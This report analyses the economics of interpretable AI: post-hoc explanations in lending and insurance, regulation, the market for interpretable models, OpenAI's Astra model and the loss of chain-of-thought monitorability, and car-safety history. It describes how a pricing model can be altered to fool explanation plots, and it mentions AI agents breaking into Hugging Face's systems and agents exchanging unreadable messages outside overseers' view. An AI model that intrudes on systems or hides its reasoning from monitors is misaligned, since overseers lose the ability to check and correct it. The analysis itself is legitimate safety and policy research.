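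Suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a neural network, which estimates the applicant's chance of default at 14%. The bank lends only below 10%, so it refuses her. The network has no scorecard lines to compare, so the bank uses SHAP, the post-hoc method from Chan's loan experiments. SHAP starts from the average prediction for a comparison group, say 6%, and divides the other 8 percentage points among the facts in her file. To calculate the share for her card balances, it estimates the prediction with and without that fact, for many combinations of the other facts, and averages the differences. It replaces each omitted fact with values from other applicants. Her balances might account for 3 points, a missed payment for 2.5, her new job for 1.5 and everything else for 1. The bank matches the three largest shares to stock phrases and prints those phrases in a letter.

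The applicant can't tell from such a letter which kind of model the bank used to refuse her, and the law doesn't require the bank to say. But the reasons from SHAP are harder to verify than the scorecard's. The network may have combined her missed payment and her balances in a way that can't be split into a separate share for each. The choice of comparison group can also change the order of the reasons. This is true of the scorecard too, but an auditor can at least see how many points each line contributed to the score.

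Banks can use SHAP, which is free, to explain a neural network's decisions in their letters to rejected applicants. A bank could therefore switch from a scorecard to a network that predicts default even slightly better. But Rudin found no such improvement with FICO's data, and without one the bank gains little by switching. That is probably at least as important a reason lenders still use scorecards as their duty to explain decisions.

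### What bank examiners expect

American banks also have to manage the risk that their models are wrong. In April 2026, three agencies replaced the main federal guidance on this, which dated from 2011. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank should validate a model, usually before first using it, by examining its design and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. For models that are hard to assess on theoretical grounds, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models. A bank could presumably put its SHAP results in the validation file.

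The guidance slightly favours simple models, because it treats complexity as a source of risk, and riskier models call for closer scrutiny. A bank that keeps its scorecard may therefore save on validation. But this incentive is weak. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance also excludes generative AI (such as language models) and agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and rescinded its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models.

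The OCC filled part of the gap in November 2026 with a framework for examiners that covers generative AI and agents, including those that make credit decisions. The OCC (2026) follows an executive order in calling the technology "Super Intelligence", but the term covers ordinary AI. Examiners may consider how much harm a system could do and how closely people oversee it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of nine factors a bank might weigh when classifying a system's risk. The law firm adds that the framework creates no new requirements and leaves banks' existing legal duties unchanged.

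*Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the guidance does not address models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The audits would probably give banks more reason to use interpretable models than the guarantee would, because a bank can produce an explanation for any model, but some models are much easier to audit than others.

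States could still ask for more. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. When federal regulators asked banks for more information about machine learning, some banks feared new rules that would hold back promising models whose decisions are hard to explain, according to *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*.

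### A pricing model that only looks fair

A regulator who accepts post-hoc explanations may approve a model that discriminates. Huang and Hooker demonstrated this for insurance pricing, using partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one characteristic, such as a driver's age. To find the average prediction for age 20, the method sets every customer's age to 20, runs the model on the altered records and averages the predictions. Many of those records describe people who don't exist, such as a 20-year-old with decades of driving experience.

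An insurer can exploit these imaginary customers. Suppose a model predicts claims from 20% of drivers aged 20 and 10% of older drivers, and 90% of the insurer's customers have driven for more than ten years. The plot would be higher at age 20, and a regulator might ask why. The insurer could alter the model to predict claims from only 8.9% of 20-year-olds with more than ten years' experience. No real customer fits that description, so nobody's premium changes. But these imaginary customers make up 90% of the average at age 20, so the average falls to 10% and the plot becomes flat.

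Huang and Hooker altered a model on this principle, so that its plots looked neutral while its predictions for real policyholders stayed largely the same. This shows that an insurer could do the same, but not that any has. They add that such tools can also mislead unintentionally. A traditional pricing table, which multiplies a base premium by a factor for age and a factor for the type of car, leaves less room for this kind of manipulation because the age factor it shows is the one used to calculate the customer's premium.

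Their main remedy, though, is to compare the model's actual outputs for real groups of customers, which works equally well on an opaque model. If an insurer only has to show that its prices are fair, a good test of outcomes may replace both the plot and the interpretable design.

### Points sheets in hospitals

Hospitals in England's National Health Service use a points sheet, the National Early Warning Score, to find patients who are getting worse. A nurse gives between 0 and 3 points for each of six measurements, including pulse, temperature and blood pressure, and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. A total of 7 or more triggers an emergency response. Like the German cost experts, the nurse has to discuss the result with colleagues. She can work out the score at the bedside and tell the doctor which measurements raised it.

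*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of these, 79% had models from the company that supplied their electronic health records, and 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data. The figures count interpretable and opaque models together, so they don't show which kind hospitals prefer. But they suggest that many hospitals use whatever models come with their records system, which leaves the supplier to decide how interpretable those models are, much as the provider does in Tsoy's model.

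### What European law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act treats the assessment of loan applications as a high-risk use of AI. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisation using them, such as a bank, to interpret the output and use it properly. Under Article 86, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, anyone significantly harmed by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A recital quoted by Springlex adds that the explanation should help them exercise their rights.

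Neither article requires a model whose computation people can read. A bank could probably satisfy Article 86 with the letter based on SHAP and an account of how the loan officer used the score. Article 13 is more demanding because it applies to the design of the system, but a developer could argue that an opaque model with a good post-hoc method is transparent enough for a bank to interpret its output.

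Article 13 also does not apply yet. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, as Euronews (2025) reported, and the European Union adopted an amending law in July 2026. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

It is less clear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its original start date as 2 August 2026. The amendment postpones parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading the right already applies. But the postponed parts include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no lending system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

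The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in use when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that wants an opaque model therefore has a reason to install it before December 2027 and avoid significant changes to its design. The delay was intended to give companies time to prepare, but some could use it to avoid the transparency rules for years.

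### Could the market divide?

Interpretable models may need to win only part of the market. Opaque models could handle work where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, such as drafting emails or writing proofs that a computer can check. Interpretable models could handle loans, diagnoses and electrical grids, where customers might pay ten times as much. Paying that much is plausible for narrow tasks. If an opaque model assesses a loan application for 2 cents and an interpretable one for 20, the extra 18 cents hardly matters on a $10,000 loan. Training can be affordable too, because a model that reads one kind of medical scan may need only about 100 million parameters, one-eightieth as many as Steerling-8B.

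Guide Labs is targeting similar customers. Adebayo lists hiring, assistance to clinicians, legal discovery (the search for relevant documents in a lawsuit) and drug design as work that demands strict reliability and accountability. Much of this work involves text, so a points sheet can't easily do it. Steerling-8B lets these customers trace an output to the training documents behind it. Adebayo says that suppressing unwanted concepts also cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger improvement than further training on 10,000 labelled examples produced. A hospital might pay for such control, but it could hardly accept a model that still produced harmful outputs 29% of the time on the requests where safety mattered most.

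High-stakes customers also lose the most from a less capable model. A buyer should compare models by the errors that remain after people have checked the output. Suppose an opaque model makes 20 mistakes in a thousand contracts, and lawyers who see only its answers catch 4, leaving 16. An interpretable, less capable model makes 30, but the lawyers can follow its reasons and catch 18, leaving 12. The law firm should buy the interpretable model. If the lawyers caught only 10 of the 30, leaving 20, it should buy the opaque one. The argument for a divided market assumes that people who can follow a model's reasons catch enough extra mistakes to outweigh the ones it adds, and this has to be tested for each kind of work.

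Even a successful niche market for interpretable models would struggle to fund models near the frontier. Suppose high-stakes customers spend $10 billion a year on AI and everyone else spends $90 billion. If the high-stakes customers pay double for interpretable models, and all developers put half of their sales into training, developers of interpretable models have $10 billion for training and developers of opaque models have $45 billion. If interpretability makes training ten times as expensive, the $10 billion buys only as much capability as $1 billion would in an opaque model, which is a 45-fold disadvantage. If developers of opaque models quadruple their training budgets each year, developers of interpretable models are nearly three years behind.

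Running costs make this worse. If an opaque model costs 30 cents to run for each dollar of sales, the high-stakes customers' $10 billion of work costs $3 billion to run. An interpretable model that costs ten times as much to run would need $30 billion, which is more than the $20 billion those customers pay and leaves nothing for training. A tenfold increase in cost is therefore bearable where computing is a tiny part of the price, as in the loan example, but not where customers mainly pay for computing.

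A much smaller tax would not solve the problem by itself. Even with no tax and no price premium, the interpretable developers in the example would have $5 billion for training against their competitors' $45 billion and would still be more than a year and a half behind. To keep up with the frontier, they would also have to win customers who don't particularly need interpretability.

A large developer could avoid this problem by selling both kinds of model. Ordinary customers would pay for an opaque general model, which the developer would also use to help build small interpretable models for banks and hospitals. That way, the banks and hospitals would not have to fund a frontier model of their own. But the most capable models would stay opaque, including those behind agents able to break into other companies' systems. Whether a task counts as low-stakes would depend on how much a mistake would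 harm the buyer, and a company in Hugging Face's position would have no say in that decision.

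## What have leading AI companies done when readable reasoning and efficiency conflict?

Leading AI companies fund research into how their models work, and in 2025 researchers from several of them jointly urged developers to keep chains of thought readable. A year later, OpenAI reportedly used recurrent depth in its GPT-6 Astra model. This technique saves computing power but lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI seems to have limited its use of the technique, so the case is evidence of both commercial pressure and restraint.

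### Why companies fund interpretability research

A developer benefits from finding faults in its own models whether or not customers care about interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. In the two-developer example, most of the lone adopter's gain of 4 came from this kind of benefit.

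*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) considers other incentives for safety research, including a better reputation and a lighter regulatory burden. A company that expects regulators to ask how its models reach decisions has a reason to prepare an answer. Publishing the research probably helps with hiring too, since many people who can train large models also want to understand them. But a company can improve its reputation and attract staff with papers alone, so a large research budget is weak evidence that the company would accept a less capable product.

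These incentives don't explain why companies differ so much. Delaney and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Seventeen were about interpretability, 12 of them from Anthropic. All three companies compete for similar customers and staff, so the difference is probably due in large part to the convictions of Anthropic's founders and researchers. It may also reflect what each company chose to publish.

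OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since done more. OpenAI published its work on weight-sparse transformers and its monitorability tests in 2025, and in April 2026 it released data and code from the tests so that other developers could report results too. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a measure of how much a model can compute without writing anything readable.

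Most of this research studies opaque models after training, or the text those models produce. The weight-sparse transformer is an exception, but Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a frontier model that way. Delaney and colleagues found few or no papers on "safety by design", the category closest to interpretable designs, and did not expect companies to become much more interested in it.

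Amodei nevertheless sees a commercial opportunity in interpretability. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use it to gain an advantage over competitors, especially in industries that place a high value on explanations, and he encouraged rivals who disliked that prospect to invest in it too. One of his examples is mortgage lending, where he considers opacity a legal barrier to using AI. The barrier is lower than he suggests, because lenders can usually satisfy the law with a post-hoc explanation. Anthropic's tools also produce post-hoc explanations, since they examine a model that is already trained. If these tools become reliable enough to sell, customers will have less reason to pay for a model that is interpretable by design.

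### What secrecy is worth

Rudin's example of COMPAS showed that a company may struggle to profit from a model that anyone can read and copy. A language model's chain of thought creates a similar problem, because a rival can use it to train a cheaper model, a practice called distillation. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that the American government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of using distillation to copy leading models, including their reasoning steps.

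OpenAI has hidden most of its models' reasoning from customers since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the main reason was to protect the chain of thought from "supervision pressure". If customers could read it, OpenAI would have a reason to train the model to make it presentable, and the text might then stop reflecting the model's actual reasoning. He gives preventing distillation as a secondary reason. Both are reasons to hide the chain of thought, so we can't tell from OpenAI's conduct which mattered more.

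When OpenAI hides a model's chain of thought from customers, its staff can still read it to look for misbehaviour, but a programmer can't use it to find out why the model keeps failing at a task. Customers therefore have little reason to pay extra for readable reasoning, or to complain if it becomes harder to read. OpenAI's incentive to keep it readable has to come mainly from its value to OpenAI.

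Kahn notes that a model may also be harder to distil if it leaves part of its reasoning unwritten. This could be another motive for recurrent depth, though probably a minor one for a company that already hides its models' written reasoning. Raschka, who writes technical books on language models, says the new technique would change little for OpenAI's customers and matters mainly to people inside the company who monitor its models.

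### The 2025 appeal

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues warned that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor chains of thought. Pachocki was one of the paper's roughly forty authors, who came from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), they asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results when releasing a model, and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy one.

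Competitors could agree on this partly because they lost little or no capability by keeping reasoning readable at the time. The authors also knew that this might change. According to the news site The Information, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, they cited the research paper that describes a technique similar to the one in Astra. But their own paper did not bind their employers, and it recommended that developers weigh monitorability against capability, which allows them to give up some monitorability.

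OpenAI has largely done what the paper recommended on testing and disclosure. It published its tests, added results to its reports on several older models, and reported a decline for Astra. It also disclosed that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for the content of their chains of thought during training, a practice Korbak and colleagues had warned against. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. Disclosures like these can embarrass a company, but they don't make its products less capable. Following the recommendation to weigh monitorability when choosing a design can reduce capability, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has followed it.

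### How recurrent depth works

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development.

A model with recurrent depth uses some or all of its layers more than once for each token it writes. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model released in July 2026. It uses each of its 22 layers twice, so every token gets 44 rounds of processing while the model stores weights for only 22 layers.

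Looping saves memory, but 44 rounds of processing take about as much computing power as 44 separate layers. A looped model can save computing power only by performing as well as a conventional model that is larger or has had more training. Kahn reports that in some studies looped models matched conventional ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

Raschka describes a stricter comparison, published in September 2026. The looped and conventional models had about the same number of weights and needed about the same computing power and working memory for each token. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less computing power in training to predict text equally well. That would save about $7 million to $18 million on a $100 million training run, compared with $50 million to $90 million at the rates Kahn reports. The lower range is probably the better guide for a frontier developer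 (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models), because such a company would compare looping with the best conventional design it could build for the same money.

The saving comes with a shorter written record. Suppose a problem takes 400 steps that have to happen in order, and each layer can do one of them. A model with 40 layers needs ten passes, and has to write text between them to carry its results forward. If it uses every layer twice before writing a token, it needs only five passes and can leave out about half of the text. If it uses every layer ten times, it can solve the problem without writing any steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step its opaque serial depth. In this example, that depth rises from 40 to 80 and then to 400. Real models don't divide up their work so neatly, but their opaque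 serial depth still limits how many steps in a row they can do without writing.

How many loops developers will be tempted to use depends on whether extra ones keep improving the model. Nanbeige's developers settled on two passes because further ones brought small gains and made training slower and less stable. Ouro, a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses four. In another experiment that Raschka describes, a 3.5-billion-parameter model stopped improving on a test of everyday reasoning after about eight loops but kept improving on mathematics and programming. Looping seems to help a model work through problems with the facts it has, but not to store more facts. Developers may therefore be most tempted to add loops for difficult, multi-step work, where a chain of thought is most informative.

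If Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) are right that conventional transformers are poor at keeping track of a changing situation, developers could want some form of recurrence even if it saved no computing power. Their paper, *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argues that with each new event, the model's record of the situation moves to a higher layer, where the lower layers can't use it, and eventually the model runs out of layers. All three authors work at Google DeepMind, where Brown-Cohen and colleagues are studying how to measure unwritten reasoning.

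### The dispute over Astra

Critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Several experts told Kahn that other companies were likely to adopt the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. No agreement had set this limit, but an informal norm can still restrain companies as long as none of them breaks it openly. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that some researchers saw any sacrifice of monitorability for performance, however small, as a "crossing the Rubicon" moment.

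Developers also risk becoming locked in to unreadable reasoning. The researcher Alex Mallen, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, expects that groups of AI agents might start exchanging unreadable data directly because it is more efficient than text. Returning to models that reason in ordinary language would then be very costly. A developer that gives up some readability for a small efficiency gain could therefore make it easier to give up more later and more costly to reverse the change.

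Pachocki replied within hours that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", its 2023 model. Hashim notes that GPT-4 could not do much in a single step, so a model at most twice as deep must still write down much of its reasoning. In the example above, Astra would be closer to the model that uses its layers twice than to the one that uses them ten times.

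The reply reassured several critics about Astra, but not about its successors. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that he was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but that a slide towards many loops seemed "super bad". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that looping has a limit, because reprocessing the same token presumably stops helping at some point, but that it is still a step towards more opaque reasoning.

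OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture, and its statements leave some doubt about what it did. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputed the report and said it had not intended Astra to write out less of its reasoning. But Hashim notes that Pachocki never denied using recurrence, and Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers defended the company by saying it had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra is highly likely to use looping, but points out that Pachocki's figure would also fit a model with more ordinary layers.

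In the report that accompanied Astra, OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, meaning that they reliably act as people intend. It did not name the limit. An internal limit can guide OpenAI's own staff, but it gives competitors little assurance. In the two-developer example with shared tools, a developer needed to be more than 75% sure that its rival would adopt an interpretable design, and a promise it could not check would probably not make it that confident.

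### Would readability have fallen anyway?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki attributes the general decline in monitorability to progress in AI and says it doesn't depend on architecture. Models now solve harder problems without writing anything down, and they have become better at controlling their own reasoning. They also work in settings where reasoning is mixed with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to train models to write those messages well, which can also affect their reasoning. This last cause is partly commercial, because customers are buying agents that do this kind of work.

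Later research supports much of this account. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training were better at solving problems without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Reducing it is the main purpose of initial training, so a developer can't easily avoid improving this ability as a side effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the relationship between perplexity and this ability.

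Raschka adds that more capable models have always tended to write less. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than the larger Sol to perform similarly, and he doubts anyone considers Sol much less interpretable as a result. A shorter chain of thought may just contain fewer mistakes and restarts.

General progress can improve unwritten reasoning, but Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes also improve it. Astra's improvement was unusually large. The UK AI Security Institute measures the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long a strong student would need to solve them. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, says Astra could solve 40-minute problems without writing any steps, while earlier models had managed 6-minute problems at most. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that general progress should have taken Astra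 only to between 5 and 9 minutes, so something else must have changed.

Doubling the depth would not obviously explain a nearly sevenfold increase either, although minutes of a student's time don't translate simply into layers. Some of the increase may not be real. When OpenAI released Astra, the institute cautioned that an earlier estimate might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI could answer much of the question by training two otherwise identical models, one with looping and one without, and publishing the difference in monitorability.

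The decline extends beyond this measure, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

If Pachocki is right, OpenAI's choice of architecture did little harm, but the outlook for readable reasoning is worse. A developer can avoid recurrent depth by using perhaps 7% to 22% more computing power in training. To avoid the effects of better initial training, it would have to sell a less capable model or accept the monitorability tax of running a smaller model for longer. Either choice would lose it far more customers to competitors than giving up recurrent depth would. An industry agreement to avoid recurrent depth would therefore remove one cause of the decline but leave better initial training, which is more expensive to avoid.

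### How much did competition matter?

Kahn connects Astra's design to customers' complaints about the cost of using leading models. The estimate by Demirer and colleagues suggests that a developer might sell about 10% more tokens if looping reduced its running costs by 10% and it passed the whole saving on to customers.

That doesn't prove that competition caused OpenAI to adopt the technique. A company with no competitors would also want to spend less on computing, and would keep more of the savings. The evidence would be stronger if a developer had added loops soon after a rival overtook it, or had justified the decision in internal documents by pointing to a rival's progress. No such evidence has emerged about Astra.

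OpenAI's restraint is also hard to interpret without knowing how much capability it gave up. If Astra resembles Nanbeige's model, where extra passes brought little benefit, OpenAI gave up almost nothing by keeping depth low. If extra passes would have made Astra much better at mathematics and programming, OpenAI chose interpretability over capability despite competition, which the prisoner's dilemma would not predict.

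The computing power OpenAI devotes to monitoring is clearer evidence that it values readable reasoning, since a developer that cared only about efficiency would not use it this way. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has estimated that monitoring its own systems takes 20% of computing power. The company also monitors every customer task in which Astra uses tools, for example to run code, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

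OpenAI has good private reasons to keep its models' reasoning readable. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators relied heavily on the chains of thought to work out what had happened. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn for *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that there were few other ways to do it. Pachocki expects progress in AI to be "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", which Kahn takes to mean that companies unable to check their models will slow down by choice or because governments make them. If so, readable reasoning would help a developer release its next model sooner, and competition would give it a reason to keep that reasoning readable.

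This incentive is real but probably too weak. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes a readable chain of thought as both a private and a public good, and concludes that companies will give up too much readability by default. OpenAI bears the cost of investigating its own accidents and of delaying a model it can't monitor, but it doesn't bear all of the harm to a company like Hugging Face, or the harm to everyone else if its example weakens the norm.

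### What rivals have done since

Other developers used recurrent depth before Astra, though in much smaller models. Nanbeige and ByteDance released theirs openly, so anyone could inspect the architecture. OpenAI was apparently the first to use it in a leading commercial model, so a competitor can now do the same without being the first to break the norm.

Researchers at the leading companies have mostly defended readable reasoning publicly. Nanda called the chain of thought "our best current tool for safety & interpretability". Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, was working at OpenAI when Astra came out. He wrote that he would love the leading companies to commit to never training a large recurrent model that people can't monitor, and his colleague Jasmine Wang also called for a commitment by several companies. Their employers have since discussed wider arrangements, including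 a joint standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026) and outside safety auditors (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

Companies are also preparing to rely less on readable reasoning. draganover reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam argued after the Astra report that the chain of thought was too fragile to be a lasting basis for safety. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that its eventual failure was no reason to break it while it was useful and had no replacement. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as roon, predicted that methods for reading a model's internal computation would be at least as good as chain-of-thought monitoring within a year. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher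 at Redwood Research, doubted that these methods would work well that soon, or match chain-of-thought monitoring unless chains of thought had lost nearly all their value by then.

The companies' interpretability research could therefore reduce their incentive to keep reasoning readable. If a developer believes it will soon be able to monitor an opaque model by examining its internals, it has less reason to give up efficiency for a readable model today. If the new methods arrive late or work poorly, the developer may already have adopted designs that are hard to reverse.

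Leading developers seldom publish the architecture of their best models, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a rival had followed OpenAI. The public learned of Astra's reported design only because someone told a journalist. Dean Ball, a policy writer who joined OpenAI, complained that people were arguing about Astra on social media with almost no reliable information, and called for independent experts to examine developers' architectural decisions.

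## When have buyers rewarded safer products in other industries?

Buyers have paid for safer cars and cleaner restaurants, mainly when they were at risk themselves and could see or trust what reduced the risk. In software, two large safety improvements spread with little pressure from buyers. Developers adopted one largely because it made their work easier, and the other spread once it was free and web browsers began warning users about sites that lacked it. How much we can learn about interpretable AI from any of these cases depends on whether buyers could verify the feature, whether they would have suffered the harm themselves, and whether the feature became cheaper as more people used it.

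### Ford's safety package

Judging by the sales record, Ford's 1956 safety package was much more successful than its reputation suggests. Car executives used to cite the 1956 models as their favourite evidence that safety doesn't sell, and Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* repeats this view, calling the package "a miserable failure".

Every 1956 Ford had stronger door latches, a mirror less likely to scatter broken glass, and a steering wheel that gave way slowly when the driver hit it. Padding for the dashboard and sun visors cost $16 extra, or $25 with seat belts. Ford set aside about $7 million, a third of its advertising budget, to promote these features.

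Ronan (1979) tested the executives' saying against sales figures in *Seat Belts*, a study for the US Department of Transportation. Ford's factory sales fell 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell 26.6%. Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%, even though General Motors (GM) had restyled its competing Chevrolets and Ford had barely changed the look of its cars. Buyers also took up the optional safety features faster than they had several other options in their first year.

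| Option on Ford cars | First year | Share of buyers who ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 | 11% to 14% |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

The figure for belts is a range because Ford announced that one in seven buyers had ordered them, while another count gives 11.2%. Orders might have been higher if Ford could have filled them, but it needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month.

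Ronan's conclusion that safety "does indeed sell" slightly overstates the evidence. The options had different prices, and at least 86% of buyers declined seat belts that Ford was supplying at cost. We also can't separate the safety campaign's effect on market share from the effects of everything else that happened that year. But the figures undermine the claim that safety drove buyers away, and they show that a sizeable minority wanted it.

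Ford dropped the safety theme within months anyway, and its executives blamed poor sales. Ronan also cites the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's account that GM executives pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes would put people off cars in general. An AI developer could meet the same objection, because advertising that customers can catch its model misbehaving reminds them that AI models in general misbehave. Companies can avoid singling themselves out by introducing a safety feature together, as carmakers later did with automatic braking.

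Car buyers in 1956 couldn't tell whether a seat belt would hold. When the testing organisation Consumers Union tested 39 brands, two-thirds failed to meet minimum standards, including belts sold as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. The carmakers' trade association, which GM dominated, had opposed one attempt to write a common standard. Buyers of "explainable" AI similarly can't tell whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. A laboratory can test a belt by pulling on it until it breaks, but nobody has an equally decisive test for faithfulness.

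A safety feature can also fail because people don't use it. In 1949, the carmaker Nash installed seat belts in 40,000 cars and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used. Similarly, a readable chain of thought protects people only if a person or a monitoring program reads it.

### Why airbags failed, then sold

GM offered airbags on large Oldsmobiles, Buicks and Cadillacs in the 1974 to 1976 model years, for $181 to $300. It had installed enough tooling to make 100,000 cars with airbags a year. Over the three years it made 10,321, about 3% of capacity.

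People disagreed about who was to blame for this. The Wall Street Journal accused GM and its dealers of discouraging sales, which Invention & Technology finds bizarre given how much GM had invested. But GM officials acknowledged that the company had partly failed to promote airbags, according to *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, part of a background paper on American safety regulation. GM had planned on a far larger scale when it expected the government to require airbags. In 1970 it told regulators that every car would have them by 1975, but it cut its plans as the proposed rule ran into delays and then a defeat in court.

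Buyers also had doubts about airbags. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System Marketing* (1983), based on company documents and interviews with dealers and consumers, concluded that sellers would have to allay the fears that let people dismiss airbags as poor value. In purely financial terms, airbags were poor value. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimated in its *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) that airbags for the whole front seat would cost an owner $364 over the life of the car, including extra fuel, and save $76 to $158 in insurance premiums. To come out ahead, the owner had to value the reduced risk of injury or death at $206 or more.

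People who already had airbags liked them much better than other car owners did. In GM surveys from 1976 and 1977, 32% of its small-car owners and 20% of its large-car owners said they would not want airbags in their next car even for free. Among owners of large cars with airbags, only 4% said so. Some of this difference must arise because people who liked airbags were more likely to buy them, but familiarity probably helped too.

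Mercedes-Benz brought airbags back in its 1984 models, and Ford followed with a driver's airbag as an $815 option on two 1986 models. By 1990, Chrysler was fitting one to every car it made. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, attribute this growth to consumers, who became more willing to pay for airbags as they heard about real experiences with them from the media and friends. One such report described a March 1990 crash in Virginia in which two Chryslers with airbags collided almost head-on at a combined 70 miles an hour and both drivers walked away.

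Mannering and Winston conclude that the market for airbags generally worked efficiently, and cast doubt on the value of safety regulation. The second conclusion is harder to accept because regulation was already shaping the market. In 1984, the government required carmakers to phase in protection that worked without any action by the occupant, starting with 1987 models. Carmakers could comply with airbags or with automatic seat belts, which wrapped around people as they closed the door or slid along a motorised track. Many buyers hated these belts, so they were choosing between an airbag and an irritating substitute, whereas GM's customers in 1974 could save money by having neither. In 1991, Congress ended the choice by requiring airbags in all new passenger vehicles.

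The rule may also have helped lower the cost. Ford's $815 was nearly four times the $220 that NHTSA estimated for a driver's airbag made in large numbers, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. An option that few people choose tends to stay expensive, which gives the next buyer a reason to decline it. GM's market research found in 1983 that support for requiring airbags in all new cars fell as the price rose, from 51% at $100 to 35% at $320 and 19% at $500.

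Higher sales volume could help interpretable AI in some ways, because a developer can spread the cost of labelling training data or building inspection tools over more customers. But the weight-sparse transformer is expensive mainly because chips handle scattered weights badly, and each additional customer would add to that expense.

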